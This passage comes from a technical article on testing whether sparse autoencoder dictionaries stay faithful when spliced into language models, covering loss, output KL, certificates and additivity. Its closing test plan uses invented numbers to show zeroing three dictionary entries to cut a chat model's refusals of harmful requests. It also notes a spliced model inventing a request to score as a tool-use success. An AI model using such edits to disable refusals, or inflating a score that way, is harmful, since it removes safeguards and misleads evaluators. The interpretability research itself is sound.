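The raw rise in loss is hard to interpret too, because each further reduction in a model's loss takes more training than the last. Gao and colleagues therefore asked how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the spliced model's loss. With their 16-million-entry dictionary spliced in, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. No later work appears to report such a figure for a frontier model, so the 10% may not describe current dictionaries.

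The conversion relies on a scaling curve, which relates loss to compute. If every doubling of compute lowers the loss by 4%, lowering the loss from 3 to 2 takes about ten doublings. The spliced model in the example above, despite its 91% score, would then match a model trained with about a thousandth of the original model's compute.

Few researchers have a scaling curve for the model they study, but they can use a family of models in several sizes instead. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. The table converts the loss increases Delisle and Tan measured after splicing into training compute by interpolating between neighboring sizes. The conversion assumes that a zeroed model would do no better than a uniform guess, which gives a loss of about 10.8.

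| Model | Original loss | Spliced loss | Loss recovered | Unmodified model with the spliced loss | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 4.11 | 97.7% | 130 million parameters | 80% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 3.30 | 98.6% | 1.0 billion | 74% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.20 | 97.0% | 1.3 billion | 19% |

With a dictionary in place, the largest model predicts text slightly worse than an unmodified model a fifth of its size, yet its loss recovered is almost the same as the other models'. Letting the main direction bypass the dictionary raises this equivalent size only from 19% to 22% of the model's actual size. These estimates are rough because each uses only one dictionary and 256 passages.

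A spliced model can have the same loss as a smaller model but different skills, for example if the splice destroys one ability and leaves the rest intact.

### Averages that hide a broken task

Output KL is an average over tokens, so it can hide damage to a rarely used skill. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and splicing raises output KL by 2 nats on those tokens, the average rises by only 0.002 nats.

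Before testing the dictionaries for GPT-2, Deshpande required that output KL be at most 1% higher than with the ordinary dictionary. All three pairs passed easily, yet Deshpande's dictionaries got worse at identifying indirect objects. Setting a limit in advance is good practice, but a limit on the average can't rule out damage to a task that hardly affects the average.

Different papers may also report output KL on different scales. *ScopeSAE* reports 495 for its own dictionary and 109 for a TopK dictionary. Its formula appears to divide by the number of passages instead of the number of tokens. If so, the values are about 0.97 and 0.21 nats per token, since each passage has 512 tokens.

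Task accuracy measures one skill at a time, and is only informative if the original model has that skill. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested GPT-2 small on WinoGrande, in which the model picks one of two words to fill a gap. The model scored 51.0% without a dictionary and 51.7% with one spliced in. Chance is 50%, so the original model had almost no skill for the splice to damage. Tasks can also rank splices differently. In Llama-3-8B, a splice at layer 24 gave higher accuracy than one at layer 30 on WinoGrande (64.6% vs. 61.9%), but lower accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning (73.6% vs. 76.2%).

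Two models can have similar accuracy and still give different answers. The unmodified Llama-3-8B scored 70.5% on WinoGrande, and a model that scores 64.6% could in principle agree with it on as few as 35% of the questions. A test of faithfulness should therefore count how many answers change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right.

Rollout success captures the feedback in robot control, but each episode yields only one yes-or-no result. At a true success rate of 90%, the standard error is 6 percentage points for 25 episodes and 1.5 points for 400. A robot can also complete the same task in different ways, so equal success rates don't guarantee the same behavior.

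### A dictionary that lowers the loss

The *ScopeSAE* dictionary from the previous section lowered the loss of Llama 3.2 1B by 0.20 and has a loss recovered of 1.03. Some splices in vision models also lower the loss, but there is more evidence about the cause in the Llama case.

For each token, the method chooses one of nine layers by computing, for each layer's activation h,

score = h · ∇ log p(target)

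This score is a linear estimate of how much the log-probability of the target token would fall if h were zero. The method standardizes the scores across layers and picks the layer with the highest score. In the main experiment, the target is the true next token, so the choice of layer could leak the answer.

Two more results make a leak unlikely as the main cause. When the target was the model's own most likely token instead of the true token, the loss still fell by 0.21. A leak should also help most where the model is wrong, but with the true token as the target, the loss fell by 0.44 on tokens that the original model had predicted correctly and rose by 0.14 on the others. Even without the true token, this differs from an ordinary splice because the model has to run once to choose the layers and again to use the reconstructions.

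The choice of layers alone does not produce the effect, since applying the same rule to ordinary TopK dictionaries, one per layer, raised the loss by 0.08. *ScopeSAE* attributes the improvement to its dictionary leaving out parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction, and tests this by splitting the reconstruction error into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Restoring the part along the gradient lowered the loss by a further 0.11, while restoring the perpendicular part raised it by 0.33.

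This is good evidence that discarding the perpendicular part lowers the loss, but calling that part "irrelevant" is misleading. It should have no effect according to the linear estimate, so an effect of 0.33 means the error is too large for the estimate to hold.

The pattern across tokens also fits a simpler explanation, in which the splice raises the probabilities of tokens the model already ranks highly. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, always gives its top choice a probability of 70%, and is right 90% of the time. Its loss is −0.9 log 0.7 − 0.1 log 0.3 = 0.44. If it gave its top choice 90% instead, its loss would fall to 0.33, even though its choices would be the same. A useful control would multiply the original model's logits by the constant that minimizes its loss, then measure how much of the 0.20 remains.

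The original model may also have been an unusually weak baseline. The reported figures imply that its loss was nearly 4 and its top prediction was correct on about 59% of tokens, if both come from the same evaluation. A model with that accuracy normally has a much lower loss.

Whatever its cause, the improvement is a departure from the original model's behavior. When the researchers fine-tuned the decoder to match the original model's outputs, output KL fell by 80%, but the change in loss went from −0.20 to +0.07, so the improvement disappeared as the spliced model came closer to the original. A loss recovered above 1 should therefore count as a discrepancy to explain, even if the change is useful.

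### Crosscoders that increase tool use

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger case. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained jointly on the activations of two models, in this case the base model Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to call software tools. Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders with different sizes, sparsity levels and designs. They then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with unedited reconstructions and tested the model on 100 prompts.

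All 48 crosscoders raised the tool-use score, by 7 to 64 percentage points. The average score rose from 19% to 50.1%. Reconstruction error barely predicted the gain, with a correlation of 0.08 and a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.36. Sampling noise probably isn't masking a strong relationship, since it explains only about a quarter of the variance in the gains. But the crosscoders had fairly similar errors, so a much larger error could still do harm.

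Shportko and colleagues suggest that the limit on active entries removes noise while keeping the features that matter most for calling tools. Another explanation is that the crosscoders may pull any activation toward patterns typical of tool calls, because half of their training samples were examples of tool use. The base model's results give this some support, since its score rose from 0% to 6.8% with reconstructions, although it never produced a call in the required format. Since a crosscoder usually encodes both models together, some of that gain could come from information about the fine-tuned model. Crosscoders trained only on ordinary web text would help separate these explanations.

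The score is easy to raise without improving the model. An answer counts as correct if the tool it names resembles any tool listed in the prompt, even if that tool doesn't suit the request. In one example, the fine-tuned model with an unedited reconstruction replied that the request was unclear and asked for details, and this counted as a failure. After the researchers strengthened one crosscoder entry, the model made up a request to split a list of numbers and called a tool for it, and this counted as a success. The test also cut off answers after 200 tokens, so a splice could raise the score just by shortening the model's reasoning.

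Shportko and colleagues note that they measured the model's tendency to emit tool calls under one fixed prompt and did not look for a prompt that would bring out more. The low starting score of 19% leaves a lot of room for a better prompt to raise it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reconstruction can substantially change a behavior in a direction that looks like progress, but weak evidence that it makes a model more capable.

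### A certificate for the original model

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose a mathematical guarantee in place of a score. They first run the dictionary on a calibration sample and collect every entry that is active there into a pool. Their certificate is then an upper limit on the original model's expected loss on new text:

original loss ≤ spliced loss + loss gap + Δ × mismatch rate + sampling allowance

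The spliced loss comes from a splice that uses only entries in the pool. The loss gap is the average absolute difference between the original model's loss and the spliced model's loss when the splice can also use entries outside the pool. The mismatch rate is the share of new samples that need an entry outside the pool. Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The sampling allowance shrinks as the test set grows.

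The certificate is "non-vacuous" if the limit is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for this model. At layer 20, the first three terms give

8.73 + 3.45 + 16.97 × 0.0201 = 12.52 bits

so the dictionary passes. Yet the spliced model picks the same most likely token as the original only 36% of the time.

It is easy to work out how much damage the test allows. Splicing almost always raises the loss, so the loss gap is roughly the spliced loss minus the original loss, and the certificate is roughly

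2 × spliced loss − original loss

The original loss is 5.29 bits. Without mismatches or a sampling allowance, a dictionary passes if the spliced loss is below (16.97 + 5.29)/2 = 11.13 bits. A dictionary can therefore raise the loss by up to 5.8 bits (4 nats) and still pass, although a rise that large reduces the typical probability of the correct token (after smoothing) to 1/57 of its original value. At layer 16, where only 18% of the top predictions matched, the dictionary failed by 0.08 bits.

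The result depends on the amount of calibration text as well as the dictionary. At layer 30, using eight times as much calibration text lowered the limit from 12.05 to 7.92 bits because the pool then covered more of the entries needed for new text.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that measuring the original model's loss directly gives a much tighter limit. The certificate is meant to test whether the route through the dictionary preserves enough information to draw any conclusion about the original model. Its separate terms are useful for diagnosing why a splice fails, but passing is a very low bar for a dictionary meant to explain behavior.

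### Whether single effects add up

Researchers often measure the effect of one entry at a time and then combine entries in a circuit or an edit. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, test whether the individual effects predict the combined effect. For each prompt, they take the 16 strongest entries, remove random subsets of them, and record how some output changes. They keep the rest of the activation fixed, including the reconstruction error.

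Let g(S) be the output when only the entries in S remain. An additive model predicts it as a constant plus one term for each remaining entry:

a(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the entries i in S

The additivity residual, SAR₁, is the fraction of the variance in g that the best additive model leaves unexplained. When SAR₁ is 0, single effects predict the effect of every combination exactly.

The toy network from the first section has two active entries, which give four combinations:

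| Entries kept | Score for "yes" | Probability of "yes" | Best additive prediction of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.0 | 88% | 90% |
| First only | 1.2 | 77% | 75% |
| Second only | 0.8 | 69% | 67% |
| Neither | 0.0 | 50% | 52% |

The effects on the score add up (1.2 + 0.8 = 2), so SAR₁ is 0. For the probability, SAR₁ is about 0.02, because equal changes in the score don't change the probability equally. SAR₁ therefore depends on the chosen output as well as on the dictionary.

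Ma and colleagues measured six behaviors in three language models. As a baseline, they rotated the 16 contributions among themselves, keeping their sum and the space they span unchanged. The dictionary's own entries had a lower SAR₁ than the rotated ones in all 18 cases. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, SAR₁ was 0.022 for the dictionary's entries and 0.120 for the rotated ones. The dictionary's entries therefore divide the activation in a way that makes their effects easier to predict, although part of the low residual comes from the network itself.

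By contrast, when 16 published steering directions were added to Llama 3.1 8B, the additive model left 64% of the variance in a multiple-choice score unexplained. Including a term for every pair of directions reduced this to 39%. Steering directions that have only been tested one by one may therefore not work as expected together.

Ma and colleagues also used six dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B to compare how well SAR₁ and FVU predict two failures of the additive model. Sign error is the share of combinations for which the additive model predicts the wrong direction of change. Selection regret is how far the combination it picks falls short of the best one available. The table gives rank correlations.

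| Behavior | FVU and sign error | SAR₁ and sign error | FVU and selection regret | SAR₁ and selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Indirect objects | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The comparison favors SAR₁ because SAR₁ and both failures describe the same additive model. FVU measures the size of the reconstruction error, and this experiment leaves that error in place. FVU's near-zero correlations show that a more accurate dictionary doesn't necessarily have more predictable entries, but they don't show how well FVU predicts the damage from replacement.

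A better SAR₁ score also may not mean a better dictionary. Small changes to an activation have nearly linear effects, so shrinking a dictionary's entries should improve its score. Ma and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed only half of each contribution, which lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine cases.

### Dictionaries meant only for description

Some researchers would object that these tests measure something dictionaries were never meant to do. A dictionary can help people find patterns in a model's activations even if the model can't run on the reconstructions.

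The objection is right for some uses. Detection rate is the proper test for a monitor that only reads the code. The objection also holds for a dictionary that suggests hypotheses for other experiments to check. But a claim that a few entries explain why a model refuses a request has to hold without the reconstruction error, so it needs a replacement test. A researcher can limit this test to refusals instead of requiring the whole model to work.

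### Faithful dictionaries with meaningless entries

The opposite objection is that faithful splicing is too easy. A dictionary could use the individual numbers of the activation as its entries, reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. Sparsity rules out this extreme case, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that the problem remains. The paper trained dictionaries on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the simplest setting, a BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features, while TopK recovered almost all of them. When some features were more common than others, every method explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three methods only 7 to 9%.

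*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that dictionaries for transformers with random weights often get reconstruction and automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks. Splicing would not expose the problem either. A random network predicts little better than a uniform guess, so even a bad reconstruction can hardly raise its loss, and loss recovered would be a ratio of two numbers near zero.

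The SAEBench tests address this objection by measuring what people can do with the entries. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries with a better balance of error and sparsity did not reliably score better on these tests. Matryoshka dictionaries, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, reconstructed activations slightly worse but separated related concepts much better.

A more recent comparison gives a similar result. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a change to the encoder that lowers the reconstruction error of existing dictionaries. On eight SAEBench classification tasks, a dictionary for Pythia-160M averaged 93.69% accuracy before the change and 93.71% after it. The tasks were only a check that the change did no harm, and a classifier that can use all 16,384 entries at once is not a sensitive test of what individual entries mean.

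Behavioral tests can show that a dictionary doesn't account for what the model does, but they can't show that its entries are the concepts the model uses.

### A test plan for one dictionary

Suppose a team has a TopK dictionary for the residual stream at a middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter chat model and wants to find the entries that make the model refuse harmful requests. The numbers below are invented. Before testing, the team writes down the tasks that matter and the largest drop it will accept on each, here 2 percentage points for refusals.

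1. **Replace the activations without editing the code.** The team leaves the first token's activation alone, replaces all the others, and reports both losses, the output KL and the share of matching top predictions. The loss rises from 2.70 to 2.79. If smaller models from the same family are available, the team also reports which of them has a loss of 2.79. It then runs the residual rule without an edit, which should reproduce the original outputs, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). This checks the code but not the dictionary.

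2. **Compare the damage with matched noise.** For each activation h with reconstruction error e, the team takes two activations x₁ and x₂ from unrelated texts and runs the model on

   h + ‖e‖ · (x₁ − x₂)/‖x₁ − x₂‖

This noise has the same norm as the dictionary's error and varies in realistic directions. Output KL is 0.11 with the dictionary and 0.10 with the noise, so the size of the error explains most of the damage, and allowing more active entries is a sensible remedy. If the dictionary's output KL had been three times the noise's, the direction of the error would have been the bigger problem, and fine-tuning on output KL would have been worth trying.

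3. **Test each task separately.** The original model refuses 1,900 of 2,000 harmful requests. The spliced model complies with 90 of these but refuses 20 others that the original answered, which brings its total to 1,830. Refusals fall from 95% to 91.5%, a drop of 3.5 points with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 4.5. The dictionary fails the limit that the team set, even though its average scores look good. The team also checks harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass the first test.

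4. **Let the spliced model write its own answers.** The team runs full conversations of the length that users actually have, including any tool calls, with the dictionary in place throughout. For a robot policy, this step would consist of complete episodes. If the spliced model scores higher than the original on some task, the team looks for the reason by reading the outputs, trying better prompts for the original model, and testing a dictionary trained on unrelated data.

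5. **Make the edit under both write-back rules.** The team zeroes three entries that seem to cause refusals and compares each result with the matching unedited run:

| Write-back rule | Refusals without the edit | Refusals with the edit | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Replacement | 91.5% | 30% | 61.5 points |

The team repeats this with random entries that are active about as often and as strongly as the original three, which should have little effect. It also zeroes the three entries one at a time to see whether their separate effects add up to their joint effect.

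In this example, the result under the residual rule alone shows that the entries influence refusals. The edit may be more effective under replacement because the error contained a copy of the removed information, or because the reconstruction left the model closer to the point where it stops refusing. To distinguish these explanations, the team can insert errors from harmless requests into the edited runs on harmful ones. If refusals then fall well below 60%, the original errors were contributing to them, and the three entries are only part of the mechanism.
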